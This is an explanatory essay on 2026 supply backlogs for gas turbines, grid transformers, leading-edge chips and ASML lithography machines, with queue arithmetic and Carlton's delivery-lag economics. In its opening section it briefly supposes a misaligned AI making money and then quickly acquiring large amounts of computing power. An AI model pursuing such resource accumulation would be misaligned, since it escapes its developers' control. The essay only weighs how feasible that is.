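# Supply backlogs and how fast money can buy power plants, chips and data centers

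## What is a supply backlog, and why does paying more not clear it?

A supply backlog is the orders a manufacturer has accepted but not yet delivered. Industries that build large, expensive things to order, such as ships and airliners, routinely have one. In 2026, companies building data centers, which house the computers that run artificial intelligence, also face long backlogs for much of what they need: gas turbines to generate electricity, transformers to connect to the grid, advanced chips, and the machines that make the chips.

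Paying more shortens these waits less than one might expect. In July 2026 GE Vernova, one of the world's three main makers of large gas turbines, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Quoted waits at its rival Siemens Energy were three years or more (Penrod 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Even a buyer with billions of dollars could therefore have to wait five years for a GE Vernova turbine.

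Even a very rich buyer cannot quickly get several of the machines needed for large-scale computing, at least by placing an ordinary order. This matters for any argument that a company, a government or a misaligned AI (an AI system with goals its developers and users did not intend) would first make a great deal of money and soon afterwards control a great deal of computing power, because that argument holds only if money can be turned into working machines quickly.

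### The queue and its arithmetic

Lead time is the time from placing an order to receiving the goods. Manufacturers schedule production in slots, each tied to a delivery date, and a new buyer normally gets the first slot that nobody else holds. When slots are scarce, a seller can sell them to the highest bidder or decide for itself how much each customer gets. Under the second practice, called allocation, even a very rich buyer might not get a slot.

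If the maker works through its orders in sequence and at a steady pace, the wait follows from one division:

wait = backlog ÷ yearly output

Suppose a manufacturer finishes 20 machines a year and has 100 on order, so a new buyer waits five years. If that buyer pays a large premium to have one machine made first, the other 100 each arrive about 2.6 weeks later, because making that machine takes a twentieth of a year. The factory still makes 20 machines that year.

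A bigger purchase delays everyone else more. If the rich buyer moves to the front of the queue with an order for 40 machines, the other customers' orders slip by two years, and the customer at the back waits seven years instead of five. The buyer's machines still arrive over two years, because the factory makes 20 a year whoever is paying. At the end of those two years, the world has as many machines as it would have had anyway, and the premium has changed only who owns them. That may be worth a great deal to a buyer who cares about being ahead of rivals, since every machine gained is one that somebody else has to wait for.

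Backlogs in dollars can mislead when the division is applied to a real company. Phillips (2026), in *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*, reported the company's total backlog as $197 billion in October 2026, but that sum covers several product lines and many years of servicing as well as new turbines. GE Vernova (2026) said on its July earnings call that servicing made up about half of the total that month.

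Backlogs can also leave out part of the queue. Turbine buyers often sign a slot reservation agreement, which holds a delivery slot before they place a firm order. At an investor conference in March 2026, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said that these customers have often put down 20 to 25% of the turbine contract price without yet having a construction contractor or a settled fuel supply. Some have not chosen a site. The company leaves these reservations out of its backlog until they become firm orders, even though the slots are no longer available to other buyers. By July 2026 it had more turbine capacity under reservation than on firm order, so dividing the official backlog by output would have counted less than half of the queue.

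### Adding output takes time to build

Paying more can move a buyer up the queue immediately, but making the whole queue move faster requires more factory space, machine tools and trained workers, which take time to add. Economists call this delay "time to build", after Kydland and Prescott (1982), *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, which sought to explain the ups and downs of the American economy after the Second World War. A crucial feature of its model is that new productive capital takes more than one period to construct, so a burst of spending today cannot raise today's capacity. Whether the model explains business cycles is open to dispute. Altuğ (1985), *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence*, estimated a very similar model and found that it left much of the variation in investment in structures and equipment unexplained. This dispute is about what causes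 booms and slumps, and doesn't change the fact that factories take time to build.

Suppose a rich customer pays the invented maker now to double its capacity, and the new production line takes three years to build. The old line delivers 60 of the 100 machines on order during those years, and the two lines together deliver the remaining 40 in the fourth year. The customer at the back of the queue waits four years instead of five. If the new line took five years to build, it would save no time on this order, because the old line would have filled the whole backlog by then. Expansion mainly helps customers who order later, or a buyer whose deal includes first claim on the new line.

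### Why the price does not rise until the queue disappears

In the simplest textbook market, a backlog would not last. Too many buyers would push the price up until some dropped out, and the rest would get their goods without a long wait. Even in that market, a higher price shortens the queue in the short run by turning buyers away, not by producing more machines. It also affects only orders that haven't been placed yet. If the invented maker tripled its price tomorrow, the 100 customers with fixed-price contracts would still be in line, and the next buyer would pay three times as much and still wait five years.

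In *Equilibrium Fluctuations When Price and Delivery Lag Clear the Market* (1983), the economist Dennis Carlton treats the wait as part of what the customer buys. A turbine delivered next year is a different good from one delivered in five years, so a maker that keeps its list price while its delivery date slips is in effect selling a worse product for the same money. Carlton's account is an alternative to the view that long waits mean prices are stuck below the level at which supply meets demand.

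The mathematics is in the working-paper version, Carlton (1980), in *Modeling Price Rigidity or Predicting the Quality of the Good*. Let p be the price, k the delivery lag, and N the number of buyers per seller. Buyers dislike a higher p and a longer k. A seller's profit rises with both, because hurrying is expensive: one unit costs less to make in a week than in a minute. Write V for a buyer's well-being and π for a seller's profit, with a subscript for how fast each changes as p or k goes up. Two equations then settle the price and the wait together:

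V_k / V_p = π_k / π_p

−N · V_p = π_p

The top equation sets the discount a buyer would want for waiting one more month equal to the discount a seller could afford to give for that month. The bottom equation sets demand equal to supply, where −V_p is the quantity each buyer orders and π_p is the quantity the seller makes. When N jumps, the market can adjust through the price and the wait. Carlton assumes that both go up, because in practice they usually move together, and then works out how much of the adjustment falls on each.

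To test whether waits help balance supply and demand, Carlton looked at six American industries from 1958 to 1972. The data didn't include delivery times, so he calculated how long a new order would have taken to fill, given the orders already waiting and the shipments that followed. This again divides the backlog by output, but uses actual later output instead of assuming a steady rate.

| Industry | Typical wait, months | Variation in wait | Variation in real price |
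|---|---|---|---|
| Textile mill products | 1.3 | 17% | 6% |
| Paper | 0.5 | 8% | 5% |
| Steel | 2.0 | 25% | 3% |
| Fabricated metals | 3.1 | 18% | 3% |
| Non-electrical machinery | 3.6 | 25% | 4% |
| Electrical machinery | 3.9 | 10% | 5% |

The variation columns give standard deviations as approximate percentages. Waits varied more than prices in every industry, and at least six times as much in steel and non-electrical machinery. In non-electrical machinery, which included turbines, a 10% longer wait was associated with roughly 4 to 5% fewer orders. So longer waits turn some buyers away, as higher prices do in the textbook account.

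Carlton's model fits 2026 only in part. GE Vernova said in July that its turbine orders in the first half of the year were priced more than 20% above those of late 2025, partly because the mix of equipment had changed. The queue grew over the same months, so price and wait rose together, as Carlton assumed they would. But the waits in his data were a few months, not several years. His model also gives every buyer who orders on the same day the same price and delivery date, so it doesn't cover a rich customer who pays to go first.

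Carlton derived that, other things equal, the less sensitive buyers are to price, the more the wait adjusts instead of the price. Carlton had expected the opposite. If this held for AI, companies that would pay almost anything for electricity would lengthen queues more than they raised prices. But the result is too uncertain to rely on. A rough comparison across the six industries suggested the opposite, if anything, and Carlton thought six such different industries were too few for a proper test.

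The model shows that a long wait can be a normal outcome, but it is less useful for explaining why a particular maker would choose a longer queue over a higher price. Long contracts are the best-supported reason. In an earlier paper, *Price Rigidity, Forward Contracts, and Market Equilibrium* (1979), Carlton showed that firms have good reason to sign long fixed-price contracts when demand is uncertain and deals are costly to arrange, and that rigid prices and delivery lags can follow even in a market that is working properly. A maker that has sold several years of output this way has little left to sell at a higher price.

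The need to keep repeat customers probably also discourages makers from auctioning places in line, though this is based more on inference than on research. About two-thirds of GE Vernova's power business in early 2026 was servicing, and customers planned to run their turbines for 20 years. A utility that lost its place to a higher bidder might take its next order, and decades of maintenance, to a competitor. A maker that expects to sell to the same hundred or so customers in 2040 may reasonably pass up the extra money an auction would bring in this year.

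Politics also gives turbine makers an obvious motive to avoid appearing to exploit their customers during a shortage, because the electricity supply depends on their products. Bloomberg reported in *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026) that GE Vernova was in frequent talks with the Trump administration about raising turbine production, though nothing in the report suggests that officials complained about prices.

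### The critical path

A data center needs many things, and it cannot open until the last of them is in place. In another invented case, chips take half a year to arrive, the building takes 1.5 years, a transformer takes 2.5 years, and the grid connection (the permission and equipment to draw power from the grid) takes four years. If the buyer starts all of them on the same day, the site opens after four years.

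Suppose the buyer now pays enough to halve the wait for chips. The site still opens after four years, because the grid connection takes that long. Halving the building time and the transformer's lead time as well would not open it any sooner, and the buyer would have spent a great deal of money and left expensive chips aging in a warehouse. Only the grid connection is worth paying to speed up. Cutting that wait from four years to two opens the site after 2.5 years, a saving of only 1.5 years, because the transformer is then the last thing to arrive.

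The critical path is the chain of steps that determines when a project finishes. In this example it is a single step, because all the steps run at the same time. When one step has to wait for another, their times add up. If the buyer had to wait two years for the grid operator to set the transformer's specifications before ordering it, the transformer would arrive after 4.5 years, and the site would open later than the grid connection alone would require.

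GE Vernova said on its July call that a large gas turbine may need another 18 months on site after it leaves the factory before it is ready to run. In March, its chief executive, Scott Strazik, had described a gap of about two years, with turbines arriving after about three years and unable to enter service until about five. A buyer who pays to receive a turbine a year early gets electricity a year early only if the construction crew and the gas pipeline are also ready a year early.

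## How long are the waits for gas turbines and grid transformers?

A new gas power plant needs a turbine to generate electricity and a transformer to raise the voltage before the electricity enters the grid. A buyer who ordered a large turbine in late 2026 could expect delivery in roughly three to five years, depending mainly on the maker. Transformers probably took two to three years. Published figures range more widely, partly because they measure different things.

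### Three makers of large turbines

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through rows of blades, which turn a shaft connected to a generator. Power plants mostly use heavy-duty gas turbines, which are large, stationary machines. The biggest can each supply around half a gigawatt (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Aeroderivative turbines, which manufacturers adapt from jet engines, are much smaller.

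The combustion gas in a modern heavy-duty turbine is hotter than the melting point of the blades. The blades don't melt because cooler air flows through narrow channels inside them, and few foundries can cast parts like that. Workers then assemble a machine that weighs several hundred tonnes and balance its rotor, which has to spin 50 or 60 times a second for decades.

GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan make most large gas turbines. Developing a new model takes many years, and a plant's lenders and insurers usually want evidence that the same model has already run for thousands of hours elsewhere, which a newcomer can't provide. Mergers have also reduced the number of manufacturers. Siemens took over Westinghouse's conventional power plant business in 1998, Mitsubishi merged its own with Hitachi's in 2014, and General Electric,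 from which GE Vernova later split, bought Alstom's in 2015.

### GE Vernova's queue, year by year

At the end of June 2026, GE Vernova had contracts for 116 GW of gas turbines. Firm orders made up 53 GW and slot reservation agreements made up 63 GW, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026).

GE Vernova's combined gas turbine orders and reservations more than doubled in a year. Industrial Info Resources reported firm orders of 29 GW and reservations of 25 GW in the middle of 2025. GE Vernova said the total rose from 62 to 83 GW in the last three months of that year, and told investors in April 2026 that it had reached 100 GW (AlphaStreet, *GE Vernova Inc GEV Q1 2026 earnings call transcript*, 2026).

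| End of | Firm orders, GW | Reservations, GW | Total, GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 29 | 25 | 54 |
| December 2025 | 40 | 43 | 83 |
| March 2026 | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| June 2026 | 53 | 63 | 116 |

Most new customers start with a reservation. GE Vernova signed contracts for 20 GW in the second quarter of 2026 and converted 10 GW of older reservations into firm orders. Its total reservations still grew by 7 GW, so about 17 of the 20 GW must have been new reservations.

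The company plans to reach an annual output of 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. Suppose it meets those targets, output stays at 20 GW in 2027, and output in 2029 is 27 GW, halfway between the 2028 and 2030 targets.

| Period | Output, GW | Left of the 116 GW |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2026 | 10 | 106 |
| 2027 | 20 | 86 |
| 2028 | 24 | 62 |
| 2029 | 27 | 35 |
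| 2030 | 30 | 5 |
| January and February 2031 | 5 | 0 |

On these assumptions, the last of the 116 GW leaves the factory around the end of February 2031, a little over four and a half years after the count. In July the company offered delivery in 2031, which fits this estimate.

The date depends heavily on how far output expands. If output stays at 20 GW, the queue lasts until the spring of 2032, and if it rises to 24 GW and stops there, until the summer of 2031. The last step, to 30 GW, is the least certain. Moses Sutton, an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas, thinks GE Vernova will expand that far only if it secures enough firm future orders, according to *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026).

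Recent shipments are another reason for caution. GE Vernova shipped 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, down from 5 GW in the same quarter of 2025. Going by the change in its order totals, it shipped about 4 GW in the first quarter, so its total for the half-year was roughly 7 GW. It would have to ship over 40% faster than that to reach 20 GW a year.

At the second quarter's pace, delivering the 116 GW would take until early 2036. It probably won't take that long, because quarterly totals swing when a few very large turbines ship a month earlier or later, and the company had already installed about 325 new machines in its turbine factories. Still, anyone promised a turbine for 2031 is relying on the company to produce faster than it had by the middle of 2026.

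The table also assumes that customers take the slots in order, which they apparently do not. Jaffe reported in August that Strazik, the chief executive, said the company was "more than halfway" to being contracted for 2031. If that means at least 15 of the 30 GW it could build that year, then at most 101 of the 116 GW is due before 2031, but planned output up to then is 111 GW. Either some earlier slots were still free, or the company expects a slower build-up than the table shows. Some customers may have picked later dates because their sites will not be ready sooner.

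By October the queue was longer, though customers were joining it more slowly. GE Vernova had signed 52 GW of new turbine contracts since January and expected to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year, according to *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (ServerNews, 2026). It had signed 21 GW in the first quarter and 20 GW in the second, which leaves about 11 GW for the third. *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (Martucci, 2026) also reports the slowdown. But 11 GW is more than twice the 5 GW a quarter that the company aims to ship. With 130 GW under contract at the end of 2026 and output on the same path, a customer at the back of the queue would wait five years, until the end of 2031.

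### Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi

Siemens Energy had 69 GW of firm orders in the middle of 2026, compared with GE Vernova's 53 GW. GE Vernova's total of 116 GW is larger because it includes reservations. In the spring, Siemens Energy expected its own orders and reservations together to reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of September, according to S&P Global.

Siemens Energy planned to deliver 15 to 16 GW of turbines in its 2026 financial year, which ended in September. At that rate, 69 GW would take about four and a half years to deliver, well above the quoted wait of about three years. Rising output explains some of the gap. The company shipped 6 GW between April and June, twice as much as GE Vernova, and at that pace it would deliver the 69 GW in just under three years. It has added capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines since 2025 and plans to add capacity for 15 more.

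In the spring, S&P Global reported that Siemens Energy had no free slots until its 2028 financial year and that those for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. Some of the 69 GW is therefore probably for delivery well after the first free slot. The next buyer could wait three years even if the factory needs longer to complete its whole backlog.

Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026) reported that Siemens Energy announced a record year in November 2026. An advertisement on a German financial news site, *Siemens Energy* (2026), put the company's total order book at €164 billion. That total would cover everything the company sells, including grid equipment and wind turbines, so the wait for a gas turbine can't be worked out from it.

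Mitsubishi's backlog is smaller but also growing. Jaffe gives it as 35 GW in one place and 32 GW in another, up from 23 GW in 2025. Between April and June the company booked ten large turbines, six for Japan and four for the United States. It aims to double its 2024 capacity, but its chief financial officer, Hiroshi Nishio, warned that this did not mean it was immediately seeking twice as many orders. Customers disappointed by the other two makers therefore cannot all count on buying from Mitsubishi instead.

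### World orders, capacity and prices

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie compared world gas turbine orders of 110 GW with manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 GW a year. GE Vernova's 20 GW and Siemens Energy's 15 to 16 GW make up 50% to 60% of that capacity. Each year of orders at that level adds 40 to 50 GW to the queue and lengthens the average wait by seven to ten months, unless output grows. GE Vernova's planned increase from 20 to 30 GW alone would cover only a fifth to a quarter of the gap between orders and capacity.

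Prices have risen quickly too. ServerNews reported that GE Vernova expected its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. In July, the company had announced an increase of more than 20%, but that was relative to the last quarter of 2025, when prices were probably already well above that year's average.

Higher costs do not explain all of the rise in prices. Siemens Energy more than doubled its profit margin before special items, to 12.4%, in the financial year that ended in September 2026. That margin covers the whole company, but doubling it would be hard if prices were only keeping up with the cost of steel and wages.

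Some buyers are giving up or waiting. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said many other customers had postponed their decisions because so much capacity had gone to data centers and to the United States. He did not say whether price or delivery dates put them off; under Dennis Carlton's account of delivery lags, both would. In October, GE Vernova had roughly 100 turbine customers in 25 countries, and only about a fifth were data center operators, so an AI company in this queue is competing mostly with utilities and other power producers.

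### Why published waits disagree

Published waits for a large gas turbine range from three years or more to five or six. Much of the difference depends on whether the estimate counts reservations as well as firm orders. At the output projected above, GE Vernova's 53 GW of firm orders would keep its factories busy for about two and a half years, until the end of 2028. Including reservations, which also hold production slots, extends that to early 2031.

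Other figures measure the wait between different points. A customer who reserved a slot in 2024 and turns it into a firm order in 2026 may count a three-year wait from the firm order, although delivery will come five years after the reservation. Other figures run until the turbine starts generating, which adds 18 months of work on site. A turbine that leaves the factory in early 2031 would then start generating in the second half of 2032, about six years after a reservation in July 2026.

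The wait also depends on the turbine model and the buyer's region. Siemens Energy's new capacity is for medium-sized turbines, which may do little to help a buyer who needs the largest ones. North American grids run at 60 cycles a second, while those in Europe and most of Asia run at 50. The largest turbines turn at the same speed as the grid, so makers design a separate version for each frequency, and a buyer in Texas can't directly use an open production slot for a 50-cycle machine.

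The earliest delivery date a manufacturer will put in a contract today is the most useful figure for a buyer with plenty of money but no place in the queue.

### Transformers and switchgear

A transformer changes the voltage of alternating current. The current in one copper coil creates a changing magnetic field in a steel core, and the field drives a current at a different voltage in a second coil. Grids use high voltages to lose less energy over long distances. Power transformers are the large units on the transmission grid, and a generator step-up transformer connects a power plant to that grid.

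Makers design most of these transformers for a particular site, so the work is slow and hard to automate. Workers stack thin sheets of electrical steel into a core, wind the coils partly by hand, insulate them with paper and dry the assembly in a vacuum oven before they fill the tank with oil. The finished transformer has to pass tests at well above its normal voltage, and if it fails, the workers open it up again.

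In mid-2025, Wood Mackenzie estimated that average lead times in the United States were 128 weeks (about 2.5 years) for power transformers and 144 weeks (about 2.8 years) for generator step-up transformers. It expected the supply of power transformers to fall 30% short of American demand that year and found that their prices had risen 77% since 2019.

Order books from late 2026 suggest that the waits have not become much shorter. Phillips reported that GE Vernova's Electrification division, which makes transformers and switchgear, had $42.2 billion of equipment on order in October and quarterly revenue of $3.9 billion. At that rate, the division would take 2.7 years, or about 140 weeks, to fill its orders. The growth rates in the same report imply just under 2.6 years in October 2025, because sales rose by half over the year but the backlog grew slightly faster.

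This estimate is rough because the division also sells equipment for very large grid projects, which customers deliberately order years ahead, and the revenue may include some services. Not all of the growth came from GE Vernova making more equipment. In early 2026 it paid about $5.3 billion for full ownership of Prolec GE, a transformer maker, and the purchase probably added existing production and orders to its books.

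Data centers are a fast-growing source of demand. GE Vernova received more than $5 billion in orders for data center electrical equipment in the first half of 2026, over twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Turbomachinery Magazine. The company earns roughly $300 million per gigawatt of data center capacity it supplies, so those orders could equip about 17 GW. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reported in August that Siemens Energy has also linked its transformer demand to data centers.

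Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030, Penrod reported. If every other maker did the same, that would be enough to close a 30% shortfall at 2025 levels of demand, but demand has clearly risen since then.

A transformer also needs switchgear, the switches and circuit breakers that connect it to the grid and cut it off when something goes wrong. A high-voltage breaker has to stop tens of thousands of amperes within a few hundredths of a second. Grid operators will not switch on a new transformer without one. GE Vernova's 2.7 years covers switchgear and transformers together, so the wait for a breaker alone could be shorter or longer. In October the company agreed to buy Trench Group, which makes high-voltage equipment for substations and transmission lines, for $9 billion. The deal should close in late 2027, but it adds no output by itself because it only transfers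 existing factories.

### Is there really a shortage?

The broker Patrick Tarver says there is no shortage and that buyers cause the delay with their approved-vendor lists. Such a list names the manufacturers whose products a utility or contractor has already checked and is willing to use. If a hundred buyers approve the same five factories, those five will have long queues even while other factories have room.

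This is plausible for transformers, because far more companies can build a transformer than a large gas turbine, including many in South Korea, Turkey, India and China. The long queues at GE Vernova and Siemens Energy are not evidence against Tarver, because well-known makers would be busy whether or not he is right. Rising prices are not evidence against him either, if they come from buyers crowding around the same suppliers. A better test would be to ask a capable but unlisted factory when it could deliver the same design. Brokers regularly see such offers, which is a reason to take Tarver seriously, but they also earn money when buyers look beyond their usual suppliers.

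Even if he is right about transformers, buyers have good reasons to keep lists of approved suppliers. A power plant whose step-up transformer fails may stand idle until a replacement arrives, which can take more than two years. Checking a new supplier also reduces the time saved. Suppose an approved factory quotes 30 months and an unlisted one quotes 12, but the buyer needs nine months to inspect the unlisted factory and review its test results. The first transformer then arrives after 21 months, which saves nine months instead of 18, and the buyer gets the full saving only from the second order.

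Loosening approved-vendor lists would not clear the backlog for large turbines, because Wood Mackenzie's figures show 110 GW of orders worldwide and factories that can make only 70 GW a year. Buyers have also started to go beyond their usual suppliers. In 2026 South Korea's Doosan Enerbility overtook Siemens Energy in the number of US gas turbine orders, according to a ServerNews headline. A buyer with no lenders, insurers or regulators to satisfy could ignore approved-vendor lists, but this would get it a transformer sooner much more often than a large turbine.

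## How long are the waits for leading-edge chips and the machines that make them?

Unlike turbine buyers, chip buyers rarely get a delivery date years ahead. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, publishes no backlog and decides how much each customer gets. In late 2026, an existing TSMC customer could expect substantial new capacity only as factories opened in 2027 and 2028. A new customer would need about five years, judging by chief executive C.C. Wei's comments on choosing a chipmaker. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most critical chipmaking machines, does not expect to meet demand in 2027 or 2028.

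### From wafer to server

Even with no queue, a customer waits about half a year for a leading-edge AI accelerator, a processor that does most of the calculation in a data center. TSMC makes the processor on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimeters across. Machines coat the wafer, print a pattern on it, etch the pattern, add new material and clean the surface, then repeat the cycle for the next layer. A leading-edge chip, which in 2026 means one made with the processes known as 3 and 2 nanometers (nm), takes more than a thousand steps over roughly three to four months. Packaging and testing take several more weeks.

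TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 3 nm wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026 and still had orders it couldn't fill, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). The newer 2 nm process is growing faster. The brokerage Wedbush expected 2 nm capacity to pass 100,000 wafers, presumably a month, by the end of 2026, according to 三立新聞網's *台積擴產進度提前 供應鏈24檔起飛*. Wei said on TSMC's October earnings call, transcribed in Chinese in 张's *台积电法说会*, that yearly 2 nm capacity would more than double in 2027. The process brought in 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter, up from 3% in the second. Total revenue rose 16% between those quarters, so 2 nm sales roughly tripled.

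None of this has closed the gap between supply and demand. In June, Wei told shareholders that it would be a long time before TSMC could meet customer demand (Morales (2026), in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*). By October he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded (郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

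The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in volume. Ordinary memory can't feed data to the processor fast enough, so these companies stack eight or more memory chips and run thousands of vertical connections through each stack. Several stacks sit beside the processor. Micron has estimated that HBM uses about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory to store the same amount of data. Shifting a production line to HBM therefore makes ordinary memory scarcer.

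Memory makers sell about a year ahead. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already taken all the memory it could make in 2026, and Micron said that December that it had agreed on price and volume for its entire 2026 HBM supply. Prices have risen so much that in July 2026, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei joked about being jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin.

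Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory. In CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging technology, the chips sit side by side on a thin layer of very fine wiring, because an ordinary circuit board can't carry enough connections between them. In July, Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed a competing technology, Intel's EMIB-T, because accelerators that Intel packages could still contain TSMC processors.

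Bigger accelerators make the packaging shortage harder to fix. Chipmakers measure a package against the largest area a printing machine can expose at once, about 8.6 square centimeters. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times that size and is developing versions nine and fourteen times that size. By area alone, a 30-centimeter wafer has room for 16 packages of the current size, nine of the next and five of the largest. A packaging line that ships the same number of wafers will therefore ship far fewer accelerators, although each will have more computing power, which offsets part of the loss.

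In the last step, server assembly, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta mount the accelerators on boards, add networking, power and cooling, and test the finished racks. This takes weeks, and an assembly hall is much easier to expand than a chip factory, so assemblers probably wait longer for parts than buyers wait for assembly. Servers also need general-purpose processors (CPUs), which compete with accelerators for wafers because TSMC makes many of them with the same leading-edge processes. Wei said in July that AI agents had revived demand for CPUs. TSMC works with customers to divide wafers so that supplies of the two chips stay in balance.

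### Why a new fab takes years

A chip factory, or fab, needs extremely clean air, stable floors and its own supplies of ultrapure water and gases. After contractors finish the building, technicians install and adjust hundreds of machines. TSMC then runs test wafers for months before it sells any output. In October 2026 it was adding four more 3 nm fabs.

| 3 nm fab | Progress in October 2026 | Volume production |
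|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Building finished, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, further fab | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | On schedule | 2028 |

TSMC announced the additional Tainan fab about 15 to 20 months before it should start volume production. That is very fast, though the company may have begun preparing before the announcement. It is also using a process it already runs on a site where it has staff and suppliers. The Arizona fab will have taken more than four and a half years from its announcement in December 2022, partly because TSMC changed its plans.

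Wei's longer estimate, five to seven years, covers developing a new process, building the capacity and raising output. Much of that time goes into yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random, a standard approximation is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip in square centimeters and D is the number of defects per square centimeter. Take a phone chip of 1 square centimeter and an accelerator chip of 8. With 0.5 defects per square centimeter, 61% of the phone chips work but only 2% of the accelerators. When engineers cut the defects to 0.1, the yields rise to 90% and 45%. Real accelerators do better than this, because designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones. But the formula shows why a new process can be good enough for phones well before it is good enough for AI.

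Finding the causes of defects is slow because a wafer takes months to make. Engineers can test single steps more quickly, but they see the full result of a change only about three or four times a year. TSMC's next process, A14, yielded close to 90% on a small test memory in July 2026, but the company doesn't plan volume production until 2028.

More money has bought more construction. TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Cliff Hou, its deputy co-chief operating officer, said in September that it was building 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere, up from the four or five it used to build at a time, and that this was still not enough (林 (2026), in *AI需求增速30年未見！台積電設備需求半年暴增90％*). According to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026), TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once output reaches its target, but it is now expanding 3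 nm even as 2 nm grows.

A rich newcomer could try to build its own fab, as Tesla and SpaceX have started to do with Terafab. In October, Wei said TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, and that TSMC would have to run any factory involved. The talks may not lead to a deal, but two companies with ample money are negotiating with TSMC, which suggests that the knowledge of how to run a fab is at least as hard to buy as the building.

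### Who gets the capacity

Nvidia and Apple still took the largest shares of TSMC's advanced chipmaking and packaging in September 2026, according to supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). But in July, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) had listed Nvidia among the companies facing shortages, which were pushing orders toward other chipmakers and packaging firms.

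Size is an obvious reason for Apple and Nvidia's priority, but they are also useful to TSMC in different ways. Apple sells huge numbers of small phone chips every year, which suits a new process whose yields are still low. Nvidia buys large volumes of both wafers and packaging and can commit to several generations of product in advance. TSMC plans capacity years ahead using its customers' roadmaps, so a customer that shared its plans in 2023 is better placed than one that first offers cash in 2026. This is an inference from how TSMC describes its planning, since it doesn't publish how it divides its output.

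Annapurna, the chip unit of Amazon's cloud business AWS, obtained more of TSMC's 3 nm capacity in 2026 after AWS increased its tape-outs of AI chips, Chen reported. A tape-out is the point at which a company sends a finished design to the fab. Designers adapt each chip to one manufacturer's process, so a buyer can't use a wafer slot at TSMC without a finished design for TSMC's process. AWS may also have paid more for the capacity.

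TSMC makes its own estimate of demand, which is lower than the total of its customers' forecasts. Wei said in July that he trusts each customer's forecast, but that the forecasts stop being true when he adds them all together. Companies that expect a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need. TSMC also checks whether data centers are progressing, so that its chips don't end up in storage, and by October it had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supplies at American sites. A customer still waiting for a turbine or a transformer may therefore also have a weaker claim to chips.

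### Stable prices in a shortage

At the same June meeting, Wei told shareholders that he would keep prices stable and not raise them. About a week later, TechNode, citing unnamed industry insiders, reported that TSMC planned to raise 3 nm wafer prices again in the second half of the year, by up to 15%. TSMC's accounts can't show whether it did. Wafers made at 3 nm brought in a third of wafer revenue in the third quarter, so a 15% increase would have lifted gross margin by only about 1.5 percentage points, and cost savings or fuller factories could have done the same.

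Wei's later remarks are consistent with both accounts. In July he ruled out sudden increases to four or five times the current price, which he said customers could not survive. In October he said that prices differ by technology and place of production, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*. By "stable" he probably means that prices will change gradually and through negotiation, with some increases.

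Even a 15% price increase would be small for a shortage this severe, and far below the rise in GE Vernova's turbine prices. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter, so $100 of sales cost it about $34. To match the 86% margin that Wei envied, it would have to charge about 2.4 times as much. If no customers left, that would add about $65 billion to its third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion. Many would leave, particularly phone makers, so the true gain would be smaller, but TSMC is clearly forgoing a lot of money.

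Wei says he does this because TSMC's customers are partners and have to succeed. Like GE Vernova, TSMC could also lose repeat customers. An analyst on the July call said several American companies were already talking to Samsung and Intel. If TSMC drove its smaller customers out of business, it would depend even more on a few very large ones.

For now, the parts of a single accelerator are sold in different ways. Memory makers have let prices rise steeply, so an outsider with enough money has some chance of outbidding others when contracts come up for renewal. TSMC sells mainly by relationship, so an outsider who offers double the price may still get no wafers. TSMC's policy could change. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that, after the October results, supply-chain sources said TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more and more openly.

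### The machines behind the fabs

Printing the finest patterns on a chip takes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes the machines that use it. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 standard EUV machines and about 130 immersion machines, an older type that prints coarser layers. It planned to increase capacity by 30% in 2027 and was studying another 30% increase for 2028.

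| Year | EUV machines | Immersion machines | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 130 | Current capacity |
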